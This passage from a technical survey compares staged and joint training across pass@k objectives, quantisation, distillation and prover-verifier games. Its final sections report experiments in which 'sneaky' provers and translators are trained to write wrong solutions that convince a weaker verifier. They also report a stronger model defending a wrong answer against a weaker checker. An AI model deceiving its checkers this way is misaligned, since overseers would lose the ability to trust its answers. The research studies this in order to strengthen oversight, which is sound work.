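| $k = 1$ | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| $k = 2$ | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| $k = 4$ | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| $k = 8$ | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |

For every number of tries up to eight, the model trained for that number did best. A developer who trained for one answer and deployed with eight tries would have a staging loss of at least 5.5 points. The same pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B, with a loss of at least 3.6 points at eight tries. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing $k$ during training can improve both pass@1 and pass@k, so stages can be useful even within this kind of training.

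Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, apply the same idea to SFT. If the model gives the demonstrated answer with probability $p$, they multiply the usual gradient by

$$\frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1 - (1-p)^N}$$

With $N = 64$, an answer of probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.72. An answer of probability 0.1 gets a weight of less than 0.01, because 64 tries will almost certainly produce it anyway. Training Mistral-7B this way on MATH, after two passes of ordinary SFT, gave a pass@64 of 67.6% and a pass@1 of 13.5%. Using ordinary SFT throughout gave 59.8% and 15.8%.

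Training for the exact deployment procedure does not always give the best result. In a majority-voting experiment by Ousherovitch and Tewari, the model trained for 16 votes scored 26.2% when both models were tested with 64 votes, while the model trained for 64 scored 24.9%. They suggest that gradients become noisier as the intended number of samples grows, which would widen the search gap.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. It maximises the logarithm of the success probability, which equals

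$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and so combines pass@k for every $k$, with less weight on larger values. On mazes and grade-school mathematics, this beat Walder and Karkhanis's method at every number of tries tested. Part of the difference may come from how that method estimates gradients. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that its estimators can give answers too much credit, and proposes a correction.

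### Why single answers can get worse

For any one problem, raising pass@1 ($p$) also raises pass@k, because the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is never negative. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two objectives can still conflict when a model learns many problems at once.

Suppose a small update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 6% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 87%. Average pass@1 falls by one point, but average pass@8 rises by about 2.7 points because eight tries still almost always solve the easy problem. Training for pass@8 therefore favours an update that training for pass@1 discourages. If the update raised the success rate on both problems, both objectives would favour it.

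Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients of the two objectives were slightly aligned at the start of training and increasingly opposed later. The drop in pass@1 matters when a system lacks a reliable checker or doesn't have time for several attempts.

Training for several attempts can also improve single answers by helping the model explore. When Chow and colleagues trained for best-of-32, single-answer accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a protein model and found that single samples improved in one task but got worse in another. In the first task, ordinary RL settled on a mediocre kind of protein, and training for the best of eight samples raised the average reward of a single sample from 3.18 to 9.82. In the second, harder task,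 training for the best of eight lowered that average from 7.26 to 5.67, although the reward of the best of 32 samples rose from 8.89 to 9.94.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Sampling more answers also gives the system more chances to find one that the checker overrates. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 49% are wrong and the checker ranks them below the correct ones, and 1% are wrong but the checker ranks them above the correct ones. Best-of-N succeeds only if the sample contains a correct answer and no overrated ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.49^N$. Accuracy rises from 50% with one answer to 92% with eight, then falls to 53% with 64 and 8% with 256.

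*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can get worse once $N$ passes a threshold. It also shows that no selection method can fully avoid the effects of the reward model's errors. For example, if the model gives the ideal answer a probability of 1%, every method can in some cases fall short of the ideal reward by at least 2.5 times the reward model's typical error. Training that makes good answers more likely lowers this bound, so how well selection can work depends partly on how the model was trained.

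In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N accuracy first rose and then fell as $N$ grew. Their proposed alternative samples answers in proportion to a cautious function of their scores, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring answer. Its accuracy did not fall as $N$ grew.

Training can also compensate for the flaws of a particular checker. Chow and colleagues rewarded their model according to whether the answer its verifier chose was actually correct, so the model learned to write answers from which that verifier chose well. Models trained without the verifier improved much less when the system used it to select answers. However, the model trained for the verifier did not significantly improve pass@N, so a developer who later replaced the verifier with a perfect checker would have trained the model for the wrong procedure.

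### When the procedure is unknown

Developers may not know how many answers a user will sample. In the two-policy example, suppose some users take one answer and the rest take eight and check them perfectly. B has the higher average accuracy unless more than 83% of users take only one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the later procedure during training avoids premature specialisation, although a model trained that way may benefit less from the procedure.

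Even when the deployment budget is known, reproducing it in training may take too much compute. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that existing methods typically assume as many samples per prompt in training as in deployment. It cites earlier work that predicted best-of-N results from far fewer than N samples by extrapolating from the highest rewards.

The best pretraining budget can also depend on the number of samples. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses the pretraining budget and the amount of repeated sampling together, and its results favour longer pretraining than would be best without sampling. However, the research on overtrained models found that longer pretraining can make later fine-tuning less successful. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model and then sample from it repeatedly has to weigh both effects.

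Joint training is even harder for search over unfinished solutions and for agents that act in several steps. Ousherovitch and Tewari's method needs a formula for how the model's probabilities affect the final output, and they warn that such a formula may not exist for some agents.

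## Compressing a trained model or removing information it relied on

A deployed system may lack something that the first stage relied on. A phone may not have enough memory for a model's weights at full precision, and a robot trained in simulation with exact positions may have only a camera in the real world. A later stage can then only approximate the first stage's result.

### Making a trained model smaller

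Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few permitted values (16 values for four bits). Pruning sets some weights to zero so the system need not store or calculate with them. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the large one, the teacher.

Quantisation can save a great deal of memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report in *GPTQ* that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each. They rounded the weights of OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, to three bits each. The model then took up about 63 gigabytes and ran on one graphics card instead of five. It also generated tokens about three times as fast, because the card had less data to read from memory.

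### Rounding one weight and adjusting the rest

The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest permitted value, which ignores how the weights interact. Suppose part of a network computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, both weights are 0.4, and only whole numbers are permitted. If each input has an average square of 1 and their product averages 0.9, changing the weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$ causes an average squared error of

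$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 1.8\,d_1 d_2$$

This is the cost function of the earlier quadratic example, with rounding errors in place of $u$ and $v$. Rounding both weights to 0 gives an error of 0.608. Rounding only the first weight to 0, then adjusting the second to minimise the error, raises the second by 0.36, to 0.76. The second weight then rounds to 1, and the error is 0.088, the lowest possible with whole-number weights.

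In general, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error, which depends only on the inputs. After rounding weight $q$ from $w_q$ to $\text{quant}(w_q)$, the best changes to the weights that are still free are

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \text{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}} \, (H^{-1})_{:,q}$$

where the last factor is column $q$ of the inverse matrix. The idea comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993. Pruning is the case in which the only permitted value is zero. Removing the first weight in the example causes an error of 0.16 if the second stays at 0.4, but only 0.03 if it moves to 0.76.

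An earlier extension of this method to rounding picked, at each step, the weight that would add the least error when rounded. It took about an hour on a network with 25 million parameters, and its running time rose steeply with network size. GPTQ rounds the weights in a fixed order instead, which lets it share most of the calculation across a layer and finish a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours. The order can affect the error. If the second weight in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the error is 0.224 when rounding starts with the first weight and 0.184 when it starts with the second. Frantar and colleagues found that such differences are generally small in large layers.

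GPTQ rounds a network's weights while trying to preserve each layer's output on 128 passages of web text. It works through the network in order and passes the text through the parts it has already rounded, so it fits later layers to the inputs they will actually receive. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| OPT model | 16 bits | 4 bits, nearest value | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, nearest value | 3 bits, GPTQ |
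|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 | 13,000 | 20.97 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 3,400 | 11.61 |
| 175 billion | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

Rounding the largest model's weights to the nearest four-bit values made it perform worse than the unrounded 13-billion-parameter model. Adjustment eliminated almost all of that loss in performance.

These figures also suggest an upper limit on the staging loss, which experiments on language models rarely provide. Rounding only narrows the choice of weights, so a four-bit model cannot beat the best 16-bit model of the same design. If OPT-175B was close to the best model that its designers could have trained, joint training could have lowered the four-bit version's perplexity by at most about 0.03. At three bits the limit is 0.34 for OPT-175B and 6.34 for the smallest model in the table, so joint training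 could help the smallest model much more. The limit applies only to models with the same number of parameters. With the same amount of memory, a developer could train a model with more parameters and fewer bits for each, and that model might beat the 16-bit original.

Researchers are still improving the way the remaining weights compensate for rounding, as in *G$^2$PTQ* (2026).

### Training with rounded weights

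Quantisation-aware training applies the constraint from the start. The program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights but rounds them whenever the model makes a prediction. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, the same obstacle that arises when training a forecaster on the decisions its forecasts lead to. A common solution is to calculate the gradient as if rounding had no effect and apply it to the full-precision copy. For example, a stored weight of 0.48 acts as 0 until updates push it past 0.5, when it starts to act as 1, and the other weights adapt to the rounded value.

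According to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024), developers usually first try rounding after training, and turn to quantisation-aware training if the result is too poor. Rounding only the weights does not reduce the compute needed for training, because the calculations still run at high precision.

Kumar and colleagues fitted formulas for both methods to 465 pretraining runs. For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $P$ bits per weight during training, the loss is

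$$L = A\left[N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right)\right]^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + E$$

where all the other letters are positive constants. Training with fewer bits thus has the same effect as using a smaller model. If the developer instead trains at 16 bits and rounds to $P$ bits afterwards, the loss rises by

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\,e^{-P/c}$$

The increase grows with the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so disturbing them does more harm. Past some point, further pretraining damages the rounded model more than it improves the original. Setting the derivative of $BD^{-\beta} + \delta$ to zero puts that point at

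$$D^{\beta + a} = \frac{\beta B}{a C}\, N^{b}\, e^{P/c}$$

so larger models and more bits postpone it.

In these formulas, the penalty for training at low precision doesn't depend on the amount of data, while the penalty for rounding afterwards grows with it. The formulas therefore predict that training at low precision gives a better result than rounding afterwards when there is enough data, but a worse one when there is very little. If real models follow the formulas when data is scarce, the low-precision runs have a search gap there, and the approximate gradients might be one reason.

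The formulas also support choosing model size and precision together. An 8-bit model with twice as many parameters as a 16-bit model needs the same memory, and Kumar and colleagues predict that it will have a lower loss after training on the same data. When they also rounded the other numbers in the calculation and assumed that compute is proportional to the number of bits, the best precision for a fixed amount of training compute was about 7 or 8 bits. Lower precision saves less on real hardware than they assumed.

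Most of these models had only 30 to 220 million parameters, although checks on models of up to 1.7 billion agreed with the predictions. Kumar and colleagues measured only the loss, not performance on tasks. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also treats low precision as a reduction in effective model size and fits its formula to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters.

### Whether longer training is to blame

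Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that more data makes rounding more harmful. They attribute the harm mainly to the learning rate, which developers normally lower towards the end of pretraining. Kumar and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not separate its effect from that of the learning-rate schedule.

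Researchers rounded the weights of hundreds of saved copies from six open training projects, whose models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding barely changed over about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

In their own experiments, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did similar damage to all the resulting models. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison with the original schedule, in which the rate falls throughout training, damage again grew with data. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow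 in a 160-million-parameter model. This is strong evidence that the schedule matters, though damage rose slightly even at a constant rate.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate lets the model settle where the loss has higher curvature, which makes it more sensitive to rounding. Near a minimum, moving a weight by $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, so the same rounding error raises the loss more when $h$ is larger. They measured a sharp rise in curvature as the learning rate fell, but present the causal link as a hypothesis.

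A developer may therefore be able to reduce the staging loss without quantisation-aware training. Among models with similar 16-bit losses, those trained with larger learning rates degraded less when rounded. Averaging several copies of a model saved during a run with a constant learning rate also helped. At full precision, the averaged 160-million-parameter model was worse than models trained with a falling learning rate, but after rounding to three bits it matched or beat them all. As with designs A and B, choosing by the ideal score can select the wrong model.

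Later training also changes how much damage rounding does. In SmolLM3, rounding to three bits did less damage after the extension to long texts, much more after midtraining on reasoning, and less again after SFT and preference training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect of rounding throughout training, while developers can still change their training choices.

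### Copying a teacher that can do more

Distillation can cause a staging loss when the best method for the teacher is not the best one for the student. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 10 difficult steps and never makes a mistake. A small model that copies this method gets each step right 80% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. Another method has 20 easy steps, each of which the small model gets right 98% of the time, so it would solve the whole problem 67% of the time. The longer method wouldn't make the teacher any more accurate, so the teacher isn't trained to use it and the student gets no examples of it. Training the small model directly for correct answers could find the longer method, but only if the model sometimes tries it.

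The loss can be just as large when the student can carry out every action but lacks information that the teacher has. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one with a prize behind it. Opening the prize door earns 10, opening the other loses 10, and looking behind them first loses 1. A teacher that is told where the prize is always opens the correct door and never looks. A student that imitates the teacher without that information sees two closed doors in every example, with the left door opened in half of them and the right door in the other half. It learns to guess and earns 0 on average. The best policy for the student is to look first, which earns 9. The missing information therefore lowers the best achievable reward by only 1, from 10 to 9, while the staging loss is 9.

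More examples from the same teacher do not help. For any observation $o$, let $\bar\pi(a)$ be the average probability with which the teacher takes action $a$ in all the situations that look like $o$ to the student. The average imitation loss is then

$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a) \log \pi(a \mid o)$$

which is lowest when $\pi(a \mid o) = \bar\pi(a)$. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this result policy averaging, and the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

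Averaging is harmful even when the student cannot look. Suppose a hint points to the right door 80% of the time. The imitator follows the hint 80% of the time, because the teacher's choice matches the hint that often. It therefore picks the right door 68% of the time and earns 3.6 on average, whereas always following the hint would earn 6.

The same thing could happen to a language model trained on answers from people who consulted a document the model cannot see. Copying the answers would teach the model to state details from the document, when it would do better to search for those details or ask about them.

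### How large the imitation gap can be

In an example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end is right and walks straight there. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see only one step ahead, a student that imitates the teacher moves left or right at random until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A student that picks one direction and turns back if necessary takes 19 on average. In a two-dimensional version, students learned nearly optimal behaviour from teachers that could see as far as they could, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther.

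*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) measured the gap in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the teacher knows where the ice is weak and walks safely across, but the student cannot see the weak patch, so it should walk around the lake. Tiger Door resembles the two-door example, with a button the student can press to reveal which location is dangerous. The reward is −2 for each step, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the hazard.

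| Task | Informed teacher | Imitator | Best possible student | Price of the constraint | Staging loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 | 6.66 | 30.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 | 4 | 56 |

The imitator crossed the ice without knowing where it was weak, and never pressed the button. The loss from optimising in stages can be measured exactly here because the tasks are small enough for the best attainable result to be known.

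Their driving simulation is more realistic. In half of the trials, a child runs into the road from behind a parked truck. The teacher knows whether a child is there and slows down only if one is. The student has only a front camera, and both cases look the same until the child appears. It learns to keep accelerating and often cannot brake in time. It should slow down near every such truck, but the teacher does so only when a child is there.

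Reinforcement learning after imitation may not repair the policy. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors, one of which opens only with a long secret code and always pays 1. One of the others pays 2 and the rest pay −2. The teacher knows which door pays 2 and goes straight to it. With $n$ doors in all, an imitator earns an average of

$$-2\,\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

or about −0.67 with four doors. The best policy without the teacher's information is to learn the code and earn 1. An agent that starts from imitation never practises the code, so RL must first undo what it has learned and then find the code by chance.

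### Why copying often works anyway

Copying loses nothing if the student can reproduce the teacher's action exactly from its own observations. If the aerial image of the lake showed the weak ice, the student could learn to cross as safely as the teacher. Warrington and colleagues prove that imitation then reaches the best policy, provided the student's network can represent it and training is exact. They expect few real tasks to meet this condition fully, and show that even a small difference from the teacher can make the result much worse in some tasks.

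A teacher also gives the student far more information than a reward at the end does. If a task requires the right choice among four actions at each of 20 steps, choosing at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A single demonstration shows the right action at every step. In distillation, a language model gets a full set of target probabilities for each token, whereas a mathematics checker gives it one number for a whole answer.

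In one of Weihs and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to cross a grid-world room with streams of lava. Imitation scored 0.88 out of a possible 1, while RL alone scored 0 after about a million steps. With walls in place of lava, imitation scored 0.96 and RL alone scored 0.09. Any loss from training in stages with imitation was far smaller than the loss from direct RL failing to find a good policy.

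When a student imitates recorded actions, its errors compound. One remedy is to let the student act and record what the teacher would do in each situation that arises. Distillation on a language model's own outputs, which Wang and colleagues used to counter forgetting, works the same way.

However, this does not close the imitation gap. A teacher that watches the student stand in front of two closed doors will still tell it to open the correct one, instead of first looking to see which it is. The imitators in Warrington and colleagues' experiments trained this way and still failed.

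### Keeping the teacher without copying its mistakes

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, uses the teacher only where the student can follow it. It trains an extra output of the student's network purely by imitation and measures the KL divergence $d$ between the teacher's choice and that output's prediction. The student's loss in each situation is

$$w \times \text{imitation loss} + (1 - w) \times \text{RL loss}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

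When the student faces two closed doors, the extra output gives each door a probability of one half, so $d = \log 2$. With $\alpha = 5$, imitation gets a weight of 0.03, and the student learns mainly from rewards. After the student has looked, the extra output can predict the teacher's choice, so $d$ is close to zero and the student learns mainly by imitation. The student can thus learn from rewards that it should look, and from the teacher what to do next.

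In the task with the secret code, ADVISOR averaged 1, the best possible result. RL alone averaged 0, imitation averaged −0.59, and the best combination of imitation and RL averaged −0.17. Weihs and colleagues designed this task to expose the imitation gap, so their tests in realistic simulated homes are more informative about ordinary use. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in reaching a given point or finding a given type of object.

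| Training | Reach a point | Find an object, after 10% of training | Find an object, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 79.0 | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| Imitation alone | 76.7 | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Fixed mix of both | 78.2 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| ADVISOR | 88.2 | 22.7 | 29.9 |

The dense signal from a teacher helped ADVISOR learn to find objects much faster than RL alone, but RL ended with a slightly higher success rate. When the task was to reach a point, ADVISOR kept a lead of about nine points over RL to the end.

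Warrington and colleagues change the teacher instead. Their method, A2D, trains the teacher and student together and repeats three steps:

1. The agents act in the environment, mostly or entirely under the student's control.
2. RL adjusts the teacher to increase the reward that a student copying it would earn.
3. The student learns to imitate the adjusted teacher.

In the two-door example, the teacher already knows the answer but would learn to look before opening a door, because a student can then copy it and earn 9. Warrington and colleagues prove that this joint procedure reaches the best policy for the student if each update is exact and the networks can represent the policies required. In practice, A2D found the best policy in both grid worlds, while RL from images failed within the same budget. In the driving task, A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation but earned more reward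 and avoided hitting the child. The method requires a teacher that training can change, so, unlike ADVISOR, it cannot use a fixed route-planning program or a human expert.

Developers can also use the extra information only to judge the student's actions. Many RL methods train a critic, a network that estimates future reward, alongside the policy. In asymmetric actor-critic training, the critic receives the true state of the environment, but the policy receives only what it will have in deployment. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes this method as widely used for robots trained in simulation. In the two-door example, such a critic rates opening the left door at 10 in half of cases and −10 in the rest, an average of 0. Once the student has learned to open the correct door after looking, the critic rates looking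 at 9 every time. The average ratings therefore favour looking, even though the critic has information the student lacks.

The policy still has to discover useful actions by trial and error, and this method also failed to learn good policies within the budget in Warrington and colleagues' grid worlds. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the same division of information to robots that must learn when to gather more information. The robot's policy learns to repeat actions in proportion to how good they were, judged using the true state or extra sensors available only during training.

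## Solving first and making the solution checkable second

Whoever checks a system's answers can also impose a deployment constraint. The checker may be unable to solve a problem but able to follow a clear solution and spot a mistake in it. Developers can reward correctness and checkability together, or first train one model to solve problems and then train another to rewrite its solutions. On grade-school mathematics, the staged approach kept far more accuracy than the joint one, but nobody has shown that people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

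### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a game between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier of an answer, right or wrong, so the verifier benefits from the prover's messages only to the extent that it can check them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models that solve mathematics problems. One model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier reads a problem $x$ and a solution $z$ and gives a score $v(x, z)$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. Ideally, the trained models meet two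 conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

In theory, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, knowing that the provers will then respond as well as they can. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game is in equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing its behaviour, exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes that the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, but real networks can represent only some of these functions.

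Each training round first trains a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and all earlier rounds, then uses RL to train the prover in both roles against that verifier. Both models restart from their original weights every round and only the solutions carry over, so each new verifier trains on incorrect solutions that fooled earlier ones.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with a verifier that typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. For comparison, they trained a prover with RL only for correct answers. It became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

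In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. But after several rounds of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, although the prover had become much more accurate.

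It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax, after Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which calls this kind of loss a performance tax.

If 80% was the best attainable accuracy without the constraint, the 20 points are the sum of the accuracy lost by requiring legible solutions and the joint run's search gap. The experiment does not show how large each part is. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their figure was too pessimistic, because the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a clear justification.

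The benefit to human readers also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Badly chosen training settings might explain some of these results.

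### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee put the two-model idea into practice by first training a solver $s$ for correctness alone and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator $\tau$ must keep the solver's answer. The sneaky translator $\tau'$ also receives the correct answer $y$ and must argue for a different one, so it can choose a wrong answer without solving the problem. The verifier has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, whichever translator wrote them.

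They also change the definition of completeness. Under the new definition, the verifier must accept the translator's solution if its answer is correct, but the answer need not always be correct. Under the earlier one, a system that got one problem wrong could not count as checkable, however clear its other solutions were.

The translator's objective averages the rewards for its two roles:

$$R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r\big(v(x, \tau(s)),\, \mathbb{1}_{\text{faithful}}\big) + r\big(v(x, \tau'(s, y)),\, 1 - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}\big) \Big]$$

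Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{faithful}}$ is 1 if the faithful translator kept the solver's answer, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the sneaky translator's answer is correct. The reward $r$ is always higher for a solution that fits the role than for one that does not. Among solutions that fit, it rises with the verifier's score.

Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The main direction of the proof has three steps:

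1. A perfect classifier would make no errors, and the verifier moves first, so in equilibrium it makes no errors on the solutions it receives.
2. If some incorrect solution could still earn a score above 0, the sneaky translator would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium.
3. If the faithful translator had changed an answer, it would gain by changing it back.

Because the first step assumes that a perfect classifier is available, the theorem does not guarantee a readable solution. A verifier that can solve every problem itself satisfies both conditions even if the translator writes only the answer. Any pressure to write a readable solution comes from the verifier's limited ability, and the theorem does not cover limited verifiers. The same is true of the theorem for the original game.

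### Results on grade-school mathematics

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B, a model about a fifth of the size, as the verifier. They trained each side on 8,000 problems, ran eight rounds of the game and tested accuracy on 1,024 other problems. They also trained a single prover with a version of the original game.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 |
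| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| Jointly trained prover | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy was about one problem. The sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool.

The design almost guarantees the high accuracy, because a translator that copies the solver's answers is as accurate as the solver. A program that deleted everything except the solver's final answer would also score 57.0%. The system is an improvement only if its solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They did observe that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

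A shorter solution is not always easier to check, as one of the paper's samples shows. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total. Before training, the translator calculated $3 \times 42 = 126$ and then $42 + 126 = 168$. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version showed the same working but gave the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, the reader has to notice that the addition is missing and do it themselves. This single example does not show how often training removed useful steps.

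### Why the joint prover did so badly

The staged system beat the joint prover by 34.6 points. A joint system that first writes private reasoning and then a proof, with all its parameters trained together, could reproduce the solver and translator exactly, so its best version would be at least as good as the staged system. If the joint prover had been built this way and both systems' solutions were equally checkable, its search gap would be at least 34.6 points.

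However, the joint prover had to write its proof without private reasoning first. Kim and Lee say that this could have been another main cause of the legibility tax. Some of the 34.6-point difference may therefore come from the systems' different designs rather than from joint training. As future work, they propose adding private reasoning to the ordinary game, which would show how much of the difference remains.

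The joint prover also had a harder learning problem. It started from a model that solved fewer than one problem in ten, and it was trained to write wrong solutions as well as right ones. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover's accuracy fall at the end of each round, and thought this might be because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. The joint prover restarted from the base model every round, whereas the solver learned mathematics once, without a verifier.

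The original prover was fairly good at such problems before the game began, which may be why its deficit was only about 20 points. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, staging also had a larger advantage for the model with less mathematical pretraining.

The baseline also differed from the original method. Kim and Lee used different models, prompts, RL algorithm and verifier loss, and told the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped in round four, when the sneaky prover failed to become as convincing as the helpful one. The 22.3% is therefore better evidence about one difficult joint run than about joint training in general. No one appears to have independently replicated the comparison yet.

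### Whether rewriting helps the reader

Other research gives reason to doubt that rewriting a finished solution makes it easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite solutions without changing the answers. Other models then judged whether each answer was correct.

The score is the judges' average accuracy over four equally weighted groups of answers. Answers are grouped by whether they are right and whether a judge who sees only the answer assesses it correctly. Equal weighting prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything from a model that is usually right. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for GSM8K, with the change from the original score in the last four columns.

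| Model that wrote the solution | Original | Formal style | Numbered steps | Simplified | Compared with other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.773 | −0.040 | −0.047 | −0.080 | +0.027 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.757 | −0.023 | −0.030 | −0.059 | +0.048 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.736 | −0.015 | −0.017 | −0.058 | +0.083 |

Every change of style made the answers harder to judge, and simplifying had the largest effect. On harder competition problems, the effects of style were small and mixed. The method in the last column compares a solution with other attempts at the same problem and points out where they disagree. It helped on both sets of problems, mostly by exposing wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a rewrite helps when it adds information, not when it only changes the presentation.

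Kim and Lee's translator receives only one solution to each problem, so its output cannot show such disagreements. But unlike a model that only follows a prompt, it was trained against a verifier, so it may have learned to include details that help with checking. These results are therefore a reason to test its solutions on readers, but they don't show that the translator failed.

Even an ordinary worked solution may not help readers judge an answer. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's solution. With so few participants, the small drop could be due to chance.

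Letting the checker ask questions may help. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a weaker Claude model questioned a stronger one that was defending a wrong answer to a graduate-level science problem. The weaker model accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. This rose to 9.1% when the stronger model was also told that its opponent was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The paper acknowledges that neither figure is an upper bound on how often another prover could succeed. A sneaky prover trained against the verifier might find weaknesses that a prompted model does not.

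### What the split gives up

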